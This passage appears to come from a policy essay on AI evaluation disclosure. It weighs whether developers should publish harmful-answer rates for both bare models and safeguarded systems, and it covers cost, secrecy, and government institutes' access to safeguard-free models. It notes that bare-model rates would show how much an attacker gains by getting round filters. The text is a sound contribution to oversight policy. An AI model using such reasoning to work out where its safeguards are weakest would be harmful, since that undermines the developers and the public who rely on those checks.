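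Developers have reasons not to publish both figures. Cost is the easiest objection to answer when the evaluation uses single requests, because the evaluator can generate and judge the bare model's answers once and then apply the filters to the saved text. Cost is a more serious objection for agents, whose runs can take hundreds of steps and have to be repeated with the safeguards on, and for systems that send blocked requests to another model.

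A developer might also want to keep the bare model's results secret. Anyone with an account can estimate how often the deployed system gives harmful answers, but the bare-model rate would reveal how much an attacker would gain by getting round the filter, and in which subjects. Publishing totals for broad categories would reveal less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers should at least disclose whether a model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. This protects the details, but readers can't work out from a yes or no how much the safeguards contribute.

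The risk of misuse arises mainly when outsiders check the figures, because they need access to a version without safeguards, which they might abuse or allow to be stolen. Publishing a rate doesn't give anyone a dangerous model. Bowen and colleagues would therefore limit such access to government institutes under strict security. CAISI's and UK AISI's 2026 tests show that governments can already get American models with the system-level safeguards off, though CAISI did not test any version without its trained refusals. Academic researchers and customers without such access have to rely on the developer's own figures for a closed model.
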